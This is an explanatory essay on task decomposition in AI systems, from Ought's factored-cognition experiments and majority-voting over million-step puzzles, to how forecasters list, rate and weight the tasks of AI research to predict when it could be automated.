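The research organisation Ought tried to settle the matter by experiment. It called the idea factored cognition, which CeSIA's textbook chapter *Task Decomposition* explains as dividing sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought (2018) described two web apps for testing it with people. In Mosaic, people answered questions through trees of subquestions, while in Relay they could divide the work however they liked.

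In Ought's Relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes to read the notes and code so far, add something, and pass the work to someone who had not seen it. The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Ought expected one player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. But the time was spread unevenly across the problems, and only 25 of them had chains of more than five players.

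One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. Players made progress more easily when an earlier player had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players. A one-line bug survived to the end of it, probably because finding it required understanding both the problem and the code. Ought drew no firm conclusion, because most players had little practice and better strategies might have emerged with time.

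In 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them check experts' work in pieces. More than 60 participants contributed over 150 hours a week. In one experiment, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

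Ought (2020) analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 claims. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method classified 69 per cent of the claims correctly. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the cut-offs to suit these same data, and other cut-offs gave accuracy as low as 55 per cent. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

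One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered through the review, and no short quotation could convey it. In eight of nine false claims that the method accepted under one setting, judges had not noticed that a piece of evidence was missing altogether.

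These results are evidence against factored cognition with a few people and small trees. They are weaker evidence about Christiano's proposal, which would use far larger trees that nobody could afford to fill with people. Language models have since made such trees affordable.

### Errors over many steps

A large tree of subtasks can fail at many points. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Now suppose the model makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer. A step succeeds if at least two attempts are right, which has probability 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or about 99.97 per cent. All 100 steps then succeed about 97 per cent of the time, using three times as much computation.

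| Steps | One attempt per step | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 5% |

This calculation requires errors to be independent, so that the same mistake does not win the vote. Each step must have an answer that someone can check, or at least compare with other answers. Someone must also know in advance how to divide the problem into steps correctly.

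Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the approach much further in a setting that came close to meeting all these conditions. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. Leading models that tried to write out a whole solution at once usually failed beyond five or six disks.

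Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (fragments of words), because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such replies. The system completed the puzzle without error.

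If each vote is right with probability *p*, there is only one wrong alternative, and an answer wins when it is *k* votes ahead, the chance of getting *s* steps right is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

At 99 per cent reliability, a lead of three votes gives about a 34 per cent chance of completing the million moves, and a lead of four gives about 99 per cent. Each vote added to the lead allows roughly 99 times as many steps, so the number of votes per step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

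However, the steps must be small. If each call makes *m* moves instead of one, two calls give the same answer only when all *m* moves match, and the expected cost grows roughly in proportion to 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹. At 99 per cent reliability per move, making 100 moves per call nearly triples the cost, and making 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000.

The experiment tested only whether models can carry out a plan. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, and they acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. They call following a plan "execution" and coming up with one "insight", and they leave insight mostly to future work. They do report promising results on multiplying large numbers with a preliminary version in which agents also propose ways to split a task and vote on the proposals.

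### When every copy makes the same mistake

Even in the Towers of Hanoi, errors were not perfectly independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. The problem is worse in other puzzles. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) used Checkers Jumping in *LEAD*. In this puzzle, two rows of *n* pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They too provided the optimal strategy and used a separate call for each move. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no mistakes on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces a side it got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time.

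Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right only 35 per cent of the time, and with enough votes the wrong answer almost always wins. Suppose a task has 99 steps that the model always gets right and one that it gets right 40 per cent of the time. The model's average accuracy per step is 99.4 per cent, higher than in the table above, but taking the majority of three answers at each step lowers its chance of finishing the task from 40 to 35 per cent. A high average score on separate steps is therefore weak evidence that a model can complete the whole task.

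Isolating each call completely adds to the problem, because a call that receives only the current position cannot detect that an earlier move was wrong. Pushkin and Abbé had the model vote as before, but when the votes disagreed, it also predicted several moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then voted on what those predictions implied. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 pieces a side from 16 to 56 per cent. The method still misses a mistake if every vote agrees on it, because the extra check runs only when votes disagree.

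The difficult moves mostly differed from model to model, so a mixed group might get past moves on which many copies of one model would fail. This is more encouraging for a laboratory with several models than for the original picture of a system that consults only copies of itself.

### Finding the right division

Outside puzzles, the model usually has to work out for itself how to divide a problem. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B do this in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025). The model first decides whether a problem is simple enough to solve directly. If not, it splits the problem, applies the same procedure to each part, and merges the results. It can also mark one part as needing another's answer, so that it solves the parts in the right order.

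In one test, the model had to take a particular letter from every word in a list and join the letters together. When it had examples of that task to copy, splitting the task began to beat direct attempts with a similar amount of computing once lists reached somewhere between 20 and 50 words. When it had only examples of other tasks, splitting began to do better between 10 and 20 words. In a second test, the model had to give the length of each word in reverse order, and splitting began to do better between five and seven words. On shorter lists, splitting mostly added chances to make a mistake.

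Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also proved that splitting a problem can help only if *d* × *m* is greater than *u*, where *u* is the chance of solving the problem directly, *d* the chance of splitting it correctly and *m* the chance of merging the answers correctly. Errors in solving the parts can only lower the chance of success below *d* × *m*. Suppose *u* is 60 per cent, and *d* and *m* are 90 per cent each, so that *d* × *m* is 81 per cent. If there are four parts, each with a 95 per cent chance of being solved, the overall chance is about 66 per cent, and splitting helps. With eight such parts it falls to about 54 per cent, which is worse than trying the problem directly.

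The proof assumes that merging cannot correct a wrong answer to one of the parts. In the experiments it sometimes did, usually when the model detected that a part made no sense and solved the whole problem itself. This helps, but only on problems the model could have solved without splitting them.

More recent systems also depend heavily on how they divide the work. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes models that call themselves on pieces of a long input, and found that they often recover from a bad first division, although the first attempt still affects overall performance. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents that understand the overall goal but divide it into steps that are wrong, incomplete or out of order. Some of these mistakes are harder to recover from. For instance, an agent that deletes the old data before checking the new copy may lose the data if the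 copy is faulty, even if it carried out each step perfectly.

Dividing a task into pieces that suit what the system can do helps. In *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents divided tasks according to the tools available for each piece, which raised success rates by up to 40 percentage points over other methods. But the pieces can be too small. In *StructRL* (2026), which trained robots on long tasks, performance first improved as the subtasks became finer and then declined, and dividing too finely did proportionally more harm on longer tasks.

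### Research and shared context

The clearest obstacle to dividing AI research into easier problems is that a useful division isn't known in advance. The result of one experiment often determines what the next should be, and a surprising result can make half the plan irrelevant. Choosing a useful division is a large part of research taste.

Some parts of research are easier to check than others. A laboratory can test whether code runs or whether a change makes training faster, although an automatic score can be faulty. Checking whether a question was worth asking is much harder. Voting doesn't help much with this, because two good research proposals rarely match closely enough to count as the same vote. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because copies of a model share its training and therefore its blind spots.

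On the other hand, errors do less damage in research than in the Towers of Hanoi, because a failed experiment need not ruin the ones that follow. If ten independent attempts each have a 20 per cent chance of success, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and a laboratory that can recognise a success can ignore the failures. So checkable results matter more to research than a very low error rate.

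Splitting a problem also adds labour when the parts share context, meaning background that every worker needs. Suppose a problem takes an hour of reading followed by ten hours of work that divides perfectly. One worker needs 11 hours. Ten workers finish in two hours but use 20 hours of labour. A hundred workers finish in an hour and six minutes but use 110 hours, so the last 90 workers increase the total labour more than fivefold to save 54 minutes. No number of workers can finish in less than an hour, and merging their results and other limits on running research in parallel would add more time. If each worker had only an hour, as Ought's players had only ten minutes, they would all spend it reading and get none of the work done.

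Short summaries leave less to read but can omit the detail that matters, as the quotations from Ebert's reviews did. Keeping everything in one long context avoids that loss, but models become less reliable as the context grows, and early mistakes influence later steps. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a compromise in which a subtask returns its answer and discards its working, so mistakes in the working don't reach the other subtasks. A wrong answer can still reach them, and the discarded working may contain the clue that would have exposed it.

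Training is another way to provide shared context, because every copy of a model starts with the background the model has learned and doesn't have to read it again. This works well for stable knowledge, such as calculus or how a laboratory's software works, but less well for last night's experimental results, because the project may have moved on by the time a new model has learned them.

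## Listing the tasks of AI research, and why the lists differ

To forecast when AI could do a laboratory's research, forecasters need to say what that research consists of. Many skip this step and extend trends in easily measured quantities, such as computing power or the length of tasks AI can complete. The research organisation Epoch AI objects that such trends leave out much of the job. An AI that can adjust a small, old language model may still be unable to coordinate five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

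Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "computer and information research scientist", and the first task listed there is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. Almost everything an AI engineer does fits that description, so a forecaster would learn very little from a rating for it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a more detailed list for AI laboratories alone.

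### Epoch AI's list

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled the list from published studies and their own brainstorming. It has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes as follows.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
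| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployments and outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

Each category has its own inputs and outputs. "Run", for example, might start with a benchmark (a standard test) and the code and machines it needs, and end with final results. Inputs matter to a forecast because a task can't start until its inputs are ready, however fast AI could do the task itself.

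Denain, Kwon and Ho also rated how far current AI automates each task.

| Rating | Role of AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
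| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a broad request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. Averaging them can also mislead. A task rated 5 and a task rated 1 average 3, which suggests collaboration on both, even though a person still does nearly all of one.

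Other scales define the top level differently. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the developers of a language model by that name rate the automation of their own work on a scale whose highest level requires AI to identify research objectives and coordinate improvement across the whole process. An AI that carried out every evaluation without help could earn Epoch AI's highest rating for that task, but it would stay one level below the top of the ZGCM-1 scale until it also chose what to work on. Full automation therefore looks further away on the ZGCM-1 scale.

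### Monitoring a training run

Epoch AI splits "Run" into monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping user-facing models stable. Monitoring means watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems as they emerge, and getting affected runs back to a healthy state.

*Infrastructure and platforms for training* describes how a team monitored the training of OPT-175B, a language model that Meta released in 2022. Team members spent large parts of the day watching curves on a screen. They paused unstable runs and restarted them from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model. When the error looked risky, they lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. They also replaced faulty machines. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that monitoring a large run can still depend on rules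 of thumb and improvised interventions.

Epoch AI splits a task if AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. For example, suppose the error in a training run suddenly jumps. Ordinary software can detect the jump and restart the run from the last checkpoint. Finding the cause is harder, because bad data, a failing chip and a high learning rate can produce similar error curves. Deciding whether to abandon a run that has already cost millions of dollars depends on what the company wants from it. A forecaster who expects AI to diagnose such faults years before it can make that decision should list diagnosis and the decision as separate tasks.

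The rule is sensible but slightly circular, because applying it requires guessing the order in which tasks will be automated, which the list is meant to help forecast. Someone who thinks diagnosis and decision come from one general ability will divide the work into fewer tasks than someone who thinks they are unrelated, and each may then find that their list supports what they already believed.

### Other divisions of the same work

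Chan and colleagues use a much shorter list, roughly following Owen's interviews with researchers, published in 2024. It has four parts: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. It starts by describing two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, watch it for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. The boundary between the two is loose. The report assigns interpreting unexpected results to scientists, but it puts analysing results with the engineers when it sorts the categories of an earlier interview study.

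Anthropic also ranks the work within its two categories, engineering and research, by seniority. A junior employee might be asked to fix a broken export button. A more experienced colleague is given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Choosing goals is therefore the top level of both engineering and research, so an AI that wrote all the code would still not have automated engineering. This division implies a later date for full automation than one that treats engineering as mostly coding.

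| Job | Epoch AI | Chan and colleagues | Toner and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an experiment's code | Build | Designing experiments | Engineer | Engineering |
| Watching a training run | Run | Running experiments | Engineer | Engineering |
| Interpreting results | Analyse | Analysing results | Either | Research |
| Choosing the next experiment | Decide | Ideas and priorities | Scientist | Research |

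Where a list places coding matters most, because coding is among the things AI does best. Under Chan and colleagues' headings, better coding counts as progress in designing experiments. A forecaster who read only the headings might think AI was learning to design experiments when it was learning to code experiments that people had designed, and so forecast too early a date.

A fourth division sorts the work by how much control people have given up. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes doing the work, reviewing what AI agents have done, and making decisions. Decisions include setting the direction of research and authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as releasing a model. The paper points out that Epoch AI's list includes choosing the next experiment, committing large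 amounts of computing power to a project, and deciding what goes into the main model. The list does not include safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents.

A company might reserve such decisions for people long after AI could make them well. Including them in a list therefore pushes back the predicted date of full automation and makes it depend partly on law and company policy. The predicted date when AI becomes capable of the work need not change.

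### Ladders of milestones

A list of parallel tasks leaves open the order in which AI will take them over. Some forecasters arrange the work as a ladder instead. Toner and colleagues propose four rungs, in roughly increasing order of difficulty:

1. Software and hardware engineering
2. Conducting experiments
3. Ideation, which includes proposing experiments and drawing conclusions from them
4. Strategy and leadership

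The rungs overlap, since planning a large software system can be harder than running a simple experiment. Toner and colleagues expect little direct evidence about strategy and leadership until shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs, which may give some indication of when it will reach the top.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 described a progression from help with programming to autonomous research. The paper divides this progression into three stages. AI first speeds up researchers who still oversee everything, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally carries out complete research cycles. One participant thought a model that was really good at coding would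 already be almost very good at machine learning research. The sample may lean towards people who take the idea of automating AI research seriously, because only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, sets out a series of more demanding milestones. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all of AI research, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at research than the best human, and artificial superintelligence is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The forecasters dated the later milestones by estimating how long people would take to get from one to the next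 without AI help, then shortening each interval to account for help from the AI systems of the time.

The first milestone requires an AI that can do "any coding task". An AI that handles 95 per cent of coding tasks has not reached it, even though the laboratory may already be working much faster, so the milestones can make the process seem to start later than it does. The dates for later milestones tend to be close together, because AI at each milestone shortens the wait for the next. If skill at choosing experiments doesn't follow from skill at coding, those later dates will be too early.

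A parallel list can lead to the opposite mistake. Someone who estimates a separate wait for each of sixty tasks may forecast too late a date, because a single, more capable model could take over many of them at once.

### How the choices move a forecast

Anthropic has divided its work more finely than Epoch AI did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, using Epoch AI's rating scale but Anthropic's own tasks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes, whose finest level has 378 kinds of task.

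If a task counts as automated only when AI does all of it, a list of broad tasks will show little automation for a long time and then a sudden jump, while a list of narrow tasks will show an earlier and smoother rise. If raters go by general impression instead, a list of broad tasks may lead to an earlier forecast, because impressive AI performance on one part of a task can raise the rating for the whole task.

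Splitting some tasks more finely than others probably does more harm than splitting all of them too coarsely. A programmer can name twenty kinds of coding task but may leave "set the research direction" as one line. If every task counts equally, AI then appears to do most of the job. Work records could introduce the same bias, since engineers write many messages about bugs and few about the hunch that made them drop a project. Epoch AI deliberately split tasks that require research taste more finely, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire it. With equal counting, this gives taste more weight and makes the forecast later.

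Counting every task equally is itself a choice of weights, and other weights can change the results considerably. The *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) first measured the share of a job's tasks for which people used Claude. It then added a measure of the time-weighted share of a worker's duties that Claude could do successfully. Data entry keyers and radiologists scored higher on the new measure, while teachers and software developers scored lower. The new measure also accounts for success, so time weighting alone may not explain these differences. The lower score for software developers is still relevant here because, of these jobs, theirs is the closest to AI research.

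Weights based on time also go out of date. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week coding and 10 choosing experiments, and AI then takes over all the coding. By her old timetable, AI has automated 75 per cent of her job. But she now spends all 40 hours choosing experiments and checking results, so by her new timetable AI has automated none of it. OpenAI expects a similar shift, in which the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' effort. A forecast that uses old timetables will therefore give an earlier date than one that uses new ones.

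OpenAI has also sorted its coding agents' output into Epoch AI's categories, in effect weighting each kind of work by how much text the agents produce for it. High-level planning made up a minimal share of that output from January to August 2026. This is weak evidence about AI's influence on planning, because an agent can recommend one experiment over another in a sentence, while the code for the experiment may run to thousands of lines. Using these shares as weights would favour tasks that generate a lot of text and make the forecast earlier.

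Weighting by cost usually pushes it later, since approving a large training run may take one afternoon and commit millions of dollars. Weighting by calendar time has a similar effect. Pistillo and colleagues cite a statement by Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. A person's two-minute reply adds little to a count of hours worked, but the wait for it may take up most of the day.

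Ideally a forecaster would weight each task by how much the research as a whole would suffer without it, but timesheets don't record that. People who think progress comes mainly from rare ideas will give most of the weight to choosing problems and forecast a later date. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That would give more weight to work AI already does well. The argument is plausible for the years between breakthroughs, but somebody still has to choose what to scale up, and a bad choice can waste a very expensive run.

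Epoch AI also considered organising its list by stage of model development: pre-training on large amounts of data, post-training to shape the model's behaviour, and inference, which means running the finished model. It decided against this because tasks such as writing code for experiments would appear under several stages, and because real training is too complicated to fit the scheme. If AI were good at a repeated task, that one skill would count several times and make the forecast earlier. However, a list divided by activity would give coding a single rating, even though an AI may write good code for a small post-training experiment and poor code for a pre-training run on thousands of chips.

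Neither arrangement shows directly whether AI has closed a loop. Suppose a laboratory has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks, about the share that Anthropic reported for its own work in August 2026. If two or three of those tasks fall in each line, people still do much of the work in every line. But AI might instead lead every task in two lines and six tasks elsewhere. Those two lines could then produce improvements with people only supervising. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report any such line separately for this reason. A forecaster who watches only the total is likely to expect the first closed loop later than it happens.

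How a list treats research taste also makes a large difference. Anthropic's use of the term covers choosing problems, telling reliable results from unreliable ones, and deciding to abandon an approach that isn't working. If these are all one skill, people will keep all three tasks until AI acquires it, which suggests that automation would come late and all at once. If they are separate skills, AI should first acquire those with quick feedback, so automation would start earlier and take longer to finish. A laboratory may learn within weeks whether it was right to scale up a post-training recipe, but it may take years to learn whether a field was worth entering.

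Contributors to *ZGCM-1* rated experimentation two levels above the design of model architectures and learning algorithms, which gives some support to the view that the skills are separate, though experimentation also takes some judgement. Anthropic suggests that taste may be just another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. This could be true whether taste is one skill or several.

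### Work that AI might do differently

All these lists start from what people do now, and AI may not need to do the same things. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise the main findings, which AI systems could skip if they had another way to share what they know. AI might even make progress in ways so unlike human research that the lists would miss them completely. Field and colleagues mention the possibility of systems that plan and program their own improvements directly, or that improve their physical hardware.

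AI is already making some human tasks unnecessary without learning to do them. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents became good at solving these problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

Cheap labour can also reduce the need for judgement. If a laboratory has twenty ideas and can test only two, someone with good judgement has to choose them. If AI makes small tests cheap enough, the laboratory can test all twenty and keep whatever works. A forecast that assumes AI must first match human judgement would then give too late a date. This only helps if small tests predict the results of large ones and the laboratory has enough chips to run them all.

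AI also adds work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's software, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic counts this among the work that would not have happened without AI. Such work raises AI's share of the company's work without taking over any task that a person was doing. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. This is a good objection to using shares of code or text, which make forecasts too early by including the added work, but it is a weaker objection to ratings for a fixed list of tasks.

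People may take on other new tasks. Chan and colleagues expect that human researchers might spend more of their time checking that experiments are designed and run correctly. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie" model, in which AI takes over some tasks and researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Research might then go very fast while people remained central to it, and a forecast of full automation based on today's tasks would give too early a date.

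However, AI can soon take over a new task. Companies that run thousands of AI agents need to check what the agents do. This was hardly a job a few years ago, and AI already does most of it. IT之家 reports that automated monitoring at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only about 50 reach a human reviewer.

A forecaster also has to decide whether to keep the list fixed. Ratings for the tasks on a list from June 2026 are easy to compare from year to year, but the automated share may approach 100 per cent while people do work that isn't on the list. A list revised every year includes the new work, but its automated share can fall just because a task was added. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking the new tasks. If researchers keep having to take on work that is hard to automate, that is some evidence that AI research will continue to need them.

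## Measuring how much of each task AI can do

Once forecasters have a list of tasks, they need to find out how well AI does each one. They can look at benchmarks, staff surveys, records of how people use AI at work, and trials in which AI attempts a whole project. There is much more evidence about tasks that are easy to check, such as coding, than about tasks such as choosing a research question.

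### Benchmarks

A benchmark gives every model the same problems and scores the answers the same way, so it is good for measuring change over time. In SWE-bench, a model receives a real program and a real bug report, and the program's own tests check whether the model has fixed the bug. Anthropic reports that models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly full marks in two years. CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum 15 months later.

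METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute software tasks in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. The time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four.

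In these figures, a model counts as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time, which is too unreliable for much of a laboratory's work. When Chan and colleagues wrote their paper, the best model was 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about an hour and ten minutes. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also point out that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need before a company could do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

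Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now prefer to forecast from uplift, which is people's speed of work with AI divided by their speed without it. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. They then extend the trend to the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. For example, if uplift is 1.5 and the remainder doubles every six months, uplift will be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months. Uplift is more directly relevant to recursive self-improvement than a time horizon is, but it is harder to measure.

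Anthropic's test, in which a model rewrites training code to run faster, resembles a step of self-improvement more than SWE-bench does. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These results depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and Anthropic warns against treating them as speed-ups of real training. Comparing the two models is more reliable because both did the same task, but the human figure doesn't show what a researcher could achieve in a month.

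*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites other tests in which agents beat experts, including by training a small language model faster and, in the case of AIDE², by improving the harness of an automated experimenter. In all these tests, people chose the goal and how to score it. The results are good evidence that AI can carry out an improvement step quickly, but not that it would have chosen a step worth taking.

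### Staff surveys

The simplest way to find out how much faster people work with AI is to ask them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, so it excluded work they took on because AI had made it easier. Anthropic finds the overall claim plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

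Respondents have to compare their output with an imagined month without AI, and METR's research suggests that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey, cited in Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size, its framing and the level of detail in its questions.

By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model were reporting that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They had reported half that a few months earlier with another model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these figures, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the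 same amount.

Surveys may be more useful for comparing groups that answer the same question. Chan and colleagues suggest using them to find out whether AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research.

### Records of use

Work records can show how much of a task AI does without relying on anyone's memory. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic's system for attributing code has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. But a line counts as Claude's even if an engineer specified in detail what to build.

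The typical engineer also merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Quality seems to have improved too. Many staff, though not all, believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026.

Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the eightfold increase still implies a substantial speed-up. To see why, suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and every unit of progress required a fixed amount of code. Even if coding took no time, she could only double her output, because the other half of her work would take as long as before. She would then need only twice as much code, not eight times as much. So either code can partly replace other work, or much of the new code adds little.

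In METR's summary, Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. A commenter on Kwa's post cautioned that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic also examines records of Claude's coding sessions, using another copy of Claude to judge whether the first clearly succeeded without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take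 two to three days.

Such records cover real work, including the interruptions and unclear instructions that benchmarks leave out. But staff choose which problems to give Claude, and their choices change. The success rate will understate Claude's progress if staff give it harder problems as it improves, and will overstate that progress if they learn to avoid problems it fails on.

### Whole projects

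In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents ran the project from start to finish, proposing hypotheses, designing and running every experiment, and sharing what they found.

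The project had a clear score. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. A method's score was the share of the gap that it recovered:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor were 60 per cent accuracy and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

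The agents had far more working time than the researchers, but a laboratory can often buy more agent time when it cannot hire more researchers. A more serious limitation is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the agents could check after each experiment whether they were making progress.

Most research questions have no such score, so some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, the company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues regard acceptance as weak evidence, partly because a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results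 imply that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Kirgis and colleagues used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and had an AI agent write its own paper on each. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differ from the data it was given before.

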